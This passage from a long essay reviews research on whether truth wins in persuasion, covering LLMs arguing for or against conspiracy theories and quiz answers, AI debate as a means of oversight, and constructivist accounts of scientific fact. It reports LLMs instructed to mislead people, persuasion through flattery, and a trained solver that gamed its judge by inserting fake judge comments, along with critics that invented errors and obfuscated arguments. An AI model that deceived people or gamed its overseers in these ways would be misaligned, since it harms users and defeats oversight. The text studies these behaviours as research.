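| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims when promoting a theory and raised belief in it the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims add little persuasive effect beyond that of true ones.

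The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused to mislead people. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. The researchers had not given it a truth constraint, so its behaviour must have come from how OpenAI trained it or set it up. Refusals create a truth advantage even if hearers can't tell good arguments from bad ones, as long as the model is right about which theories are false.

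### Questions with known answers

In experiments on conspiracy theories, the true position is nearly always a denial that the conspiracy happened, and it is also the respectable view. Either of these might affect how easily people accept it. Quiz questions avoid this problem because the right answer doesn't have to be a denial or the respectable view.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for right answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, whom the researchers paid for persuading the quiz taker. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and a partly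 different set of questions.

| Persuader | Right answers when alone | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. It had far more opportunities to mislead than to correct, because about 70 of every 100 answers that people gave alone were right. Assuming that nobody moved away from the answer Claude recommended, it corrected about 12 of the 30 wrong answers, or 41%, and spoiled about 15 of the 70 right ones, or 22%. Human persuaders corrected 26% and spoiled 11%, and DeepSeek corrected 34% and spoiled 23%. Truth therefore had an advantage with all three, as a share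 of the answers each persuader could have changed.

On Goldman's standard, though, the change in accuracy is what counts. A person who got good and bad advice from Claude equally often would have scored about 69%, slightly less than the 70% she would have scored alone. Liu and colleagues had warned quiz takers that the advice might not be helpful, so a perfect reasoner could have ignored it and done no worse.

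Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used harder questions and measured success among people who disagreed with the persuader. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe and only its own volume once it sinks. In a preliminary test, only 19% of students got this right. Participants answered 30 such questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an LLM, that argued for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie.

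Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues picked out the 677 conversations in which the LLM disagreed with the participant and its earlier record couldn't favour truth or falsehood. The LLM persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. This 10-point advantage for truth depended heavily on how confident participants had been. The estimated advantage was about 1 point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. The confidence scale ran from 0, for no idea which answer was right, to 100, so 50% corresponds to a credence of about 0.75.

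Nearly all of the difference came from people who had started with the right answer. The LLM had an estimated 82% chance of talking them out of it if they had been 50% confident, and a 60% chance if they had been 90% confident. People who had started with the wrong answer were almost as easy to persuade when they were very confident as when they weren't. People who were confident and right probably often had good reasons, which helped them see what was wrong with the LLM's argument. But confidence was a poor guide to being right, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Only about a fifth of answers came with that much confidence, and people usually ask an AI about things they don't know.

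Arguments seem to matter as well as prior knowledge. In one experiment, some participants saw only a hint that named A or B as the correct answer, without giving reasons. With no feedback on earlier questions, false hints changed 32% of people's answers and true hints 25%, so the true answers evidently weren't more believable on their face. In conversation, the LLM succeeded 48% of the time with false answers and 81% with true ones. However, the LLM that argued for true answers had also been right in earlier rounds, so some of that gap could reflect accumulated trust. On the first question alone, the figures were 59% and 65%, too close to establish a difference.

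### Humans, and models that give up

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared human persuaders with GPT-5, which replaced the GPT-4.5 used in the earlier experiments. On the last of the five questions, people succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with the right answer and 63% with the wrong one, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). GPT-5 was about as persuasive with a false answer as a person was with a true one. Truth had an advantage of 32 points with human persuaders and 15 with GPT-5, but these advantages didn't differ significantly either, so we can't conclude from this experiment that truth has a smaller advantage when the persuader is an LLM.

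Much of the human advantage probably came from people arguing badly for claims they didn't believe. When persuaders had to argue against their own first answer, they succeeded 74% of the time with true answers and only 26% with false ones. When they argued for their own first answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. Someone who sincerely believes a falsehood seems to argue for it better than someone who is lying, which limits the protection this advantage offers.

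LLMs sometimes had a similar difficulty. Across the four experiments, they abandoned a false answer in 8% of the conversations where they had to argue for one, but abandoned a true answer in only one of 1,467 conversations. After conceding, an LLM won people over just 8% of the time. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, so it is half its final size on day 9. When the LLM had to argue for day 5, it gave up 54% of the time.

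Excluding conversations in which the LLM conceded shrinks the overall truth advantage, which then just misses statistical significance (p = 0.053). But some of those concessions happened because the false answer was so hard to defend, which is one way truth could be expected to win. Excluding them therefore probably understates the advantage, as Jones and colleagues point out. The advantage may also disappear as models improve. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though the researchers had dropped the sourdough question and others that had often led to concessions.

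Jones and colleagues raise a further doubt about the LLM results. The right answer was also the one the model would have given if asked, so the LLM may have argued better for it because its training favoured it, not because it was true. If so, a model whose training favoured a falsehood might argue better for the falsehood. The results for human persuaders offer some reassurance, because people were about as successful at arguing for right answers they had first got wrong (57%) as for those they had got right (55%).

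LLMs may have persuaded people partly through flattery as well as argument. When an LLM flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of success were about two and a half times as high as when it didn't, even after Jones and colleagues adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. GPT-5 flattered people much less often than GPT-4.5 did.

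### Learning whom to trust

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn how reliable an LLM is over five conversations. In their first experiment, the LLM was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and participants saw the correct answer after each one. On the last question, the LLM that had always been right persuaded participants 95% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 61% of the time. Participants had been unsure about this question, which helps explain why so many still followed an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row.

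When participants didn't see the correct answers, the LLM's record made almost no difference. It persuaded them 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 89% if it had always been wrong. In the earlier conversations, they had resisted false claims more often than true ones, but resisting a claim didn't make them trust the LLM less afterwards. People can therefore be harder to persuade of false claims in each conversation and still fail to recognise an unreliable source.

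Accurate feedback protects people from a source that is usually wrong, but it can also make them more vulnerable to one that is usually right and then lies. In the third experiment, the last question was one that the participant had answered correctly with great confidence, and the LLM always argued for the wrong answer. An LLM with a perfect record talked 67% of people out of the right answer if they had seen that record confirmed, and 38% if they hadn't. An LLM that had always been wrong persuaded 21% of people with feedback and 48% without it.

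Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive over the ten questions of their quiz, but only when it argued for wrong answers. Its success rate in those cases fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it were also less likely to follow Claude's advice later. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants didn't become warier in this way, perhaps because they weren't paid for right answers.

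General trust in AI doesn't favour truth. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoyed thinking hard were harder to persuade, but people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject weren't. Participants were also poor at telling a mistaken LLM from a deliberately misleading one. When they knew the LLM had always been wrong, they rated error and deception about equally likely.

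### Corrections and sharing

To correct the false beliefs participants had acquired, Costello and colleagues told everyone in the promotion groups that the AI might have used false information, and a second LLM then rebutted the false claims in the first conversation. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its initial level. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails finished at 10%. In Study 4, people whose theory had been debunked also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed down.

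This is a kind of truth advantage, since correction reversed the effect of promotion but not the effect of debunking. But people received the correction immediately, from an LLM that had the whole transcript and the instructions given to the LLM that had misled them. They also learned that their first source was unreliable, so we can't tell from the study how much the rebuttals achieved by themselves. Nobody tested whether a dishonest "correction" would undo an honest debunking just as easily. Outside an experiment, people may never receive a correction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month.

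Truth had a larger advantage in what people were willing to share. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, which wasn't statistically significant, even though both models had changed private belief at least as much by promoting theories as by debunking them. The same difference in sharing appeared among people whose belief hadn't moved in the direction the LLM argued for.

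Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that might be false because doing so could damage their reputation. If so, people may hold back because conspiracy theories are disreputable, rather than because these particular theories are false. The same caution would then stop them from sharing good evidence of a real conspiracy.

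## Whether open contest between advocates helps truth win

Nearly every AI persuader in those experiments was the only one addressing its listener, so nobody else could supply what it left out. The obvious remedy is to add an opponent, and people have argued for centuries that open debate favours truth over error.

John Milton claimed that truth wins in open contest. "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" he asked in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet against a law that required printers to get a licence for each book. He offered little evidence for the claim, and his own confidence in it was limited, since he opposed tolerating Catholicism.

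John Stuart Mill was more careful in *On Liberty* (1859). He gave four reasons for letting people defend opinions that nearly everyone rejects:

- The opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it assumes that he can't be wrong.
- It may be partly true, and may supply something that the accepted opinion lacks.
- If nobody contests a true opinion, people come to hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it.
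- They may even forget what it means and go on repeating the words.

Of Mill's reasons for open debate, only those about silenced truths and half-truths imply that debate will make people's beliefs more accurate. He could be right that unchallenged beliefs turn into prejudices even if debate spread as many errors as truths.

Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood. He said truth's real advantage is that people will keep rediscovering it until it survives. He thought free discussion often made committed partisans worse and mainly benefited calmer bystanders. He also wanted people to hear each opinion from someone who believed it. The quiz experiments of Jones and colleagues support this view, since their human persuaders argued for false answers much better when they had first given those answers themselves.

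### The market for ideas

In 1919 the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is whether a thought can win acceptance in the competition of the market. Truth wins by definition if acceptance makes an idea true, but if acceptance is only a sign of truth, we need a reason to expect the market to favour true ideas.

In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox looked for a reason to think that open competition helps truth win, but didn't find one in economics. Economists can prove that, under certain conditions, competition gives consumers what they want as efficiently as possible. But people also want news that amuses them or flatters their side, and a perfectly competitive market will supply as much of it as they will pay for. Even when people want the truth, as when choosing a drug, they often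 can't tell which seller is providing it.

The best-known evidence about what people share comes from *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. The study followed about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all about stories that fact-checking organisations had rated. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, which took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Removing automated accounts didn't change this. The false stories were more novel, which may be why people shared them more.

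Fact-checkers choose which stories to check, so the stories they check may not be typical of the news. Vosoughi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second sample that fact-checkers hadn't chosen, but their result still concerns contested stories, not everything on Twitter. A retweet also doesn't show that anyone believed the story. False stories had spread in larger, deeper and broader chains than true ones, but when Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander re-analysed the data in 2021, they found that the differences in depth and breadth nearly vanished between chains of equal size. False stories therefore seem to have been more contagious, but to have spread in much the same way as true ones.

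This counts against Milton if a "free and open encounter" means letting everyone publish. It is weaker evidence against him if the phrase means that people hear both sides, because most people who saw a false story on Twitter didn't see anyone answer it, and nobody had to hear both sides before passing it on.

### An opponent in place of suspicion

In a courtroom, two advocates argue the same question before a judge who has to listen to both. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed such contests in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A hearer who faces a single seller can learn everything if she assumes the worst about whatever he hides. Milgrom and Roberts asked when an opponent could protect a hearer who isn't suspicious at all.

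In the earlier example of ten studies of a useless drug, a salesman raised a trusting patient's credence to 0.89 by showing her only the three favourable ones. Now suppose a rival who wants her not to buy the drug shows her the other seven. She takes these at face value too and ends at 0.06, the same credence a suspicious patient would have reached without the rival.

The general argument is similar. If the patient is about to settle on a wrong conclusion, an advocate who can prove the truth and would rather she knew it will speak up. She can therefore end up wrong only if nobody with the evidence has a reason to correct her.

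This protection depends on the advocates having opposed interests and the same evidence. A rival who sells a similar drug may not want to mention studies that count against both drugs, and one who has found only three of the seven unfavourable studies can lower the patient's confidence only to 0.5. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition alone doesn't generally protect an unsophisticated hearer. They also assumed, as Milgrom had for a single seller, that nobody can forge evidence.

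The patient must also have time to take everything in. Suppose each side may show her up to three of the ten studies. About 70% of the time, whether or not the drug works, she sees three on each side and stays at 0.5, even if the ten studies together favour one side. With this limit, her truth advantage is about 0.13, compared with 0.04 when she hears only from the salesman and 0.61 when she sees all ten studies.

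### Groups that argue a problem through

In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

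In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to students. Only 9% of those who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. At that rate, about 40% of the groups would include someone who could solve the task alone, so the members of many groups probably worked out the answer together. There were only 20 groups, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

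Discussion helps here because anyone who sees the point about the 7 can show it to the others. Confidence seems to matter less. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier found in 2014 that people with the right answer to a reasoning problem could convince their group even when they were less confident than its other members.

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and judge their arguments. This would explain why people readily find arguments for their own side and rarely test them, but are more demanding of other people's. In a 2016 experiment by Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, some participants took their own earlier arguments for another person's, and more than half of them then rejected those arguments. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*,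 cite further support from studies of young children and of different cultures. The evolutionary claim is harder to test than the behaviour, but argument between people could correct their biases even if reasoning evolved for something else.

When nobody can demonstrate the answer, the view with the most supporters tends to win. David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed many experiments in 1976 and found that discussion usually moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In some experiments, each member holds a different piece of the evidence, and the group must combine the pieces to find the best option. A 2012 review by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod found that such groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full evidence.

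Even debaters who want the truth may not reach it. Handfield and colleagues model two debaters who value true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each valid argument rules out some combination of beliefs, and a debater whose own combination is ruled out must move to the nearest one left. Directly challenging a set of beliefs finds the truth fastest but forces debaters to change their minds often, so each may prefer to leave it to the other. In some versions of the model, making both debaters care more about truth leaves their beliefs less accurate. If debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, a long debate can also rule out the truth, and further argument may then lead them away from it.

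### Debates between AI systems

Some AI researchers hope to use debate to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Developers train the models by rewarding the one the judge picks. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, the models should learn to argue for true answers.

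An opponent can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose one model claims that White can force a win from some chess position. The judge can't examine every possible line of play. But an opposing model can name a reply meant to save Black, and the two can play out that single line until the judge can see who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that two perfect debaters can use this method to lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on a much larger class of problems than one adviser could.

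They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that received only six pixels of each image. In the debates, an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar could pick misleading pixels but couldn't make up false ones. The judge identified the digit correctly 88.9% of the time in these debates, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

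Later experiments with language kept this feature. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a short story that the debaters could quote but the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

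Akbir Khan and colleagues had LLMs debate questions of the same kind in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy and LLM judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without the story or any help. With human judges, the true side therefore won by 88% to 12%, a truth advantage of 76 points. This was partly because debaters could use verified quotations to prove what the story said.

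Debate helped less when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), from Google DeepMind, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate still beat a form of consultancy in which a single adviser is randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, but it often didn't beat letting the judge answer unaided. That form of consultancy is easy to beat, since the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

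### Human judges and LLM judges

Later experiments have tested judges who start with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy about COVID-19 claims by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One was supersonic aircraft, which some participants believed had never existed. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

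| What participants read and did | Right before | Right after reading | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a new question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two LLMs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have come from people guessing again. But accuracy rose in every group that read a debate, so a modest benefit is plausible. Discussion afterwards added little. The best result, 65.3%, came from combining several people's separate answers, weighted by confidence.

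LLM judges were less consistent. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also told some LLM judges to hold a general belief that was either true or false. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when it was told to hold the true belief and less accurate when it was told to hold the false one, as though it had picked out the arguments that supported that belief. But the model may only have been playing a part, so this is weak evidence about judges that are sincerely mistaken.

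When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, outnumbered judges often switched to the majority's answer. In panels of three, those with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the judges were different models.

Other work suggests that the judge's ability matters a great deal. On questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. In the COVID-19 study, LLM judges given human personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues' findings therefore don't justify the conclusion that debate helps people but not machines.

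Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identify more specific conditions under which debate helps. One model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability.

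A judge can also respond more to the advocate's skill than to the merits of the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four LLMs write arguments for both sides of 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, and had 20 LLM set-ups decide the cases. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so it should have made no difference which advocate argued a side if only the merits counted. Yet the stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 70% of the time, and the strongest beat the weakest up to 90% of the time with some judges. These cases have no agreed answers, so the stronger advocates may sometimes have won by raising a better point. But they tended to win whichever side they argued, so a gap in skill could easily hide a modest advantage from arguing for the truth.

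### Training models to win

The original proposal was to train models by making them debate, and judging finished debates doesn't test that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters learned to win, again on stories the judges couldn't read.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker Google model, which could see the whole solution, judged whether each one was right, and the solver's reward depended on that verdict. The researchers used an answer key only to measure progress. When the solver worked without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to fool the judge, most often by inserting comments made to look as if the judge had written them.

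Adding a critic that earned rewards when the judge rejected a solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the answer key determined the rewards. The difference at the peak is small, but with the critic, accuracy held up through further training. This matters for questions without an answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

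The critic didn't become honest, however. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to quibble with them, because it wasn't rewarded for agreeing. Without a word limit, it wrote ever longer objections and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited its objections to 150 words or fewer. They think critics will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. In a similar experiment they describe, a critic learned to win with spurious objections even as the solver became more accurate.

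Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject, since a judge can check a calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect LLM judges to have more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely plausible one when the answer is a matter of judgement.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The chess example works because the second model can find the move that refutes the first model. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a case where it can't, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The honest debater can only challenge steps at random, so each challenge has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the flaw. The honest debater can object that such a long argument probably contains a mistake, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of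 the same length.

One solution is to make debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to write, even if the AI's own version is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick one of these claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A prover gains nothing from making an argument with a flaw that it can't find itself, because the estimator can give the smaller claims low probabilities and the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator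 can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has.

These rules also reject some sound arguments. Suppose an argument depends on 1,000 independent steps. If each step has a 99.99% probability of being true, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. If each has a 99.9% probability, the conclusion's probability falls to about 37%. No human judge could reliably tell 99.99% from 99.9%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover a win only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. They compare this to software with enough tests that no single test is decisive. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. The theorem concerns ideal players, so it doesn't show whether real models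 would learn to play this way.

### What a contest needs

A contest gives truth an advantage when the advocates can find and prove the relevant facts and the judge can check the step on which they disagree. Evidence can sometimes make up for what the judge doesn't know. Verified quotations let people judge questions about a story they had never read, and an opponent's evidence can protect a patient who doesn't know how salesmen select studies. But more skilled advocates don't make up for a judge who can't check anything, because their skill may only make them more persuasive.

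The evidence is mixed on whether letting advocates reply to each other helps the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit of their debates, and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues also saw no gain from a rebuttal with their usual judge. But when they prevented the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, even though the solver responded partly with capital letters and accusations. The right to reply therefore seems to matter most when the judge can't easily check claims itself.

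## Are facts themselves made by societies?

Researchers could measure a truth advantage in quizzes because they had an answer key. A constructivist may ask whether the answer to the question about the canoe and the rock describes how water behaves or only what physicists have agreed to say about it. If agreement makes facts, persuading everyone of something makes it true, and it is pointless to ask whether evidence leads people to the truth more often than fear does.

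### What people call socially constructed

*The Social Construction of What?* (Hacking, 1999) lists books on the social construction of everything from authorship and quarks to Zulu nationalism. Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, found that these writers usually start by arguing that something isn't as inevitable as it seems. Some make this argument about an idea or a way of classifying things, and others about something in the world, such as rent or a rock. A few make it about facts, truth or reality, which Hacking calls "elevator words" because they raise a discussion from the world to people's statements about it.

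People choose how to classify things, but this barely weakens the case for evidence. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo. In each group, 20 people have a stroke that causes lasting damage. Another 30 on the drug and 60 on the placebo have a brief blockage that clears within a day. If doctors count only lasting damage as a stroke, the drug prevents none (20 against 20). If they also count brief blockages, it prevents 30 (50 against 80). Doctors choose the definition, but they don't choose how many patients meet it. A salesman can mislead a patient by switching definitions, but she can protect herself by asking which one he is using.

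Institutions such as money depend on people more deeply, because no coin or banknote would be money if nobody treated it as money. Hacking's example is rent, which wouldn't exist without human practices. Yet it isn't a matter of opinion that a particular tenant owes $850 on the first of the month, and her lease is good evidence that she does.

Some claims about institutions become true because people believe them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. The rumour is false at first but becomes true as depositors withdraw their money. A frightening lie can therefore leave people with a true belief. Anyone measuring whether persuasion by evidence gives truth an advantage would have to judge such claims by whether they were true before the persuasion began.

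The case for evidence would be in much more trouble if every fact were like the bank's failure. Fact constructivism says that all facts are socially constructed, including the fact that a drug prevents strokes. *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, is the best-known attack on this view. According to John Searle's review in The New York Review of Books, the book defines a socially constructed fact as one that could only have held because of what some social group happened to do.

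Many people who call science a social construction don't go so far as to say that societies make facts. The sociologist Andrew Pickering argues that physicists could have developed an equally successful physics without quarks. Hacking points out that this is compatible with there being one true theory, since physicists might reach it in different ways. Evidence could still favour the true answer to whichever questions they asked.

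### How TRF became a fact

*Laboratory Life* (1979), by the French philosopher Bruno Latour and the British sociologist Steve Woolgar, is the most famous attempt to show people constructing a scientific fact. Latour, who had no scientific training, spent nearly two years from October 1975 in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute, watching the staff as an anthropologist might watch a tribe. He concluded that their main product was writing. A paper cost the laboratory about $60,000 in 1975, and its purpose was to persuade other scientists to stop doubting a claim.

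Latour and Woolgar sorted scientific statements into five types, according to how much the wording qualifies them. These invented examples concern TRF, the hormone in their main case study:

1. Perhaps TRF is a peptide.
2. There is some evidence that TRF is a peptide, but it needs further tests.
3. Guillemin's group has reported that TRF is a peptide.
4. TRF is a peptide.
5. Nobody mentions it, because everyone in the field takes it for granted.

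In their account, a statement becomes a fact when other scientists drop the qualifications and start to use it. They admit that wording is only a rough guide to whether a claim is accepted as fact, because adding a reference can make it look either better supported or more open to dispute.

TRF (thyrotropin releasing factor) comes from the hypothalamus, in the brain, and causes the pituitary gland to release a hormone that acts on the thyroid. In 1962 most physiologists believed that the brain controlled this hormone, but nobody knew the structure of the substance it used. Guillemin set out to find it, and in 1963 he published 14 conditions that any claim to have found a releasing factor should meet. Earlier claims no longer qualified, and meeting the conditions required expensive equipment and enormous numbers of animal brains. A Japanese researcher named Schibuzawa, who had already claimed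 to have isolated TRF, gave up research, although most of his claims later turned out to be right.

By 1966 Guillemin's group doubted that TRF was a simple peptide (a short chain of amino acids), because none of the enzymes they tried destroyed its activity. Guillemin's rival Andrew Schally had found three amino acids in equal amounts, but they made up only 30% of his sample. Schally trusted Guillemin's suggestion more than his own result. He ordered synthetic compounds of the three amino acids, found that none was active, and concluded that the other 70% of the sample must be essential.

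In January 1969, when their main funder was threatening to withdraw, Guillemin's colleague Roger Burgus reported that the same three amino acids made up 80% of a purer sample. Burgus then tested all six possible orders of the three. None was active until he chemically altered the chains, and then exactly one was. A further alteration brought this compound closer to natural TRF, but in July his group still saw slight differences and wrote that TRF was not the compound. That September he managed to get natural TRF into a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts the fragments of a molecule by mass. Nobody in the field could find a meaningful difference between the results for natural and synthetic TRF. Scientists began to write that TRF was the compound, instead of "like" it. Laboratories with no interest in how TRF had been identified were soon ordering it from chemical companies, and Guillemin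 and Schally each received a share of a Nobel Prize in 1977.

### What Latour saw and what he inferred

Latour didn't see any of this happen, because the dispute over TRF's structure had ended six years before he arrived. He and Woolgar reconstructed it from papers, citations and interviews. Latour did watch researchers make and abandon smaller claims. In one week, they took a peak on a chart for a new substance on Tuesday, blamed it on the instrument on Wednesday, took it for a substance again on Thursday, and had dropped that idea again by Friday.

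From this material, Latour and Woolgar draw the much stronger conclusion that reality can't explain why a statement became a fact, because scientists could call TRF's structure real only once they had stopped arguing about it. They argue that when a dispute ends, the statement seems to split into a sentence and the object it describes, and that people then reverse the order of events by treating the object as the reason for the sentence. Statements match objects so well, they write, because the two are "the same thing". Yet they also say that TRF is a solid fact, and that calling it constructed doesn't make it unreal.

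The history shows that money, reputation and trust affected what scientists believed about TRF and when, but not that the molecule lacked its structure until 1969. If sheep had been producing the same three amino acids for millions of years, a visitor to the laboratory would have seen the same false starts, quarrels and dropped qualifications, so these observations have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence for fact constructivism. Other details fit more easily with a molecule that already existed. Both groups wanted an active compound and kept failing to make one, and their agreement about what to test didn't determine which of the six would work.

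Hacking defends part of Latour and Woolgar's argument. He says that someone who has given all her reasons for believing in the big bang shouldn't add "and it is true" as a further reason. That seems right, since Burgus couldn't look up TRF's structure and compare it with his results. But the structure could still affect what his instruments recorded, and therefore what he believed. A truth advantage needs only this kind of influence. Trials of a useful drug succeed more often because the drug works, even though nobody running them knows yet that it does.

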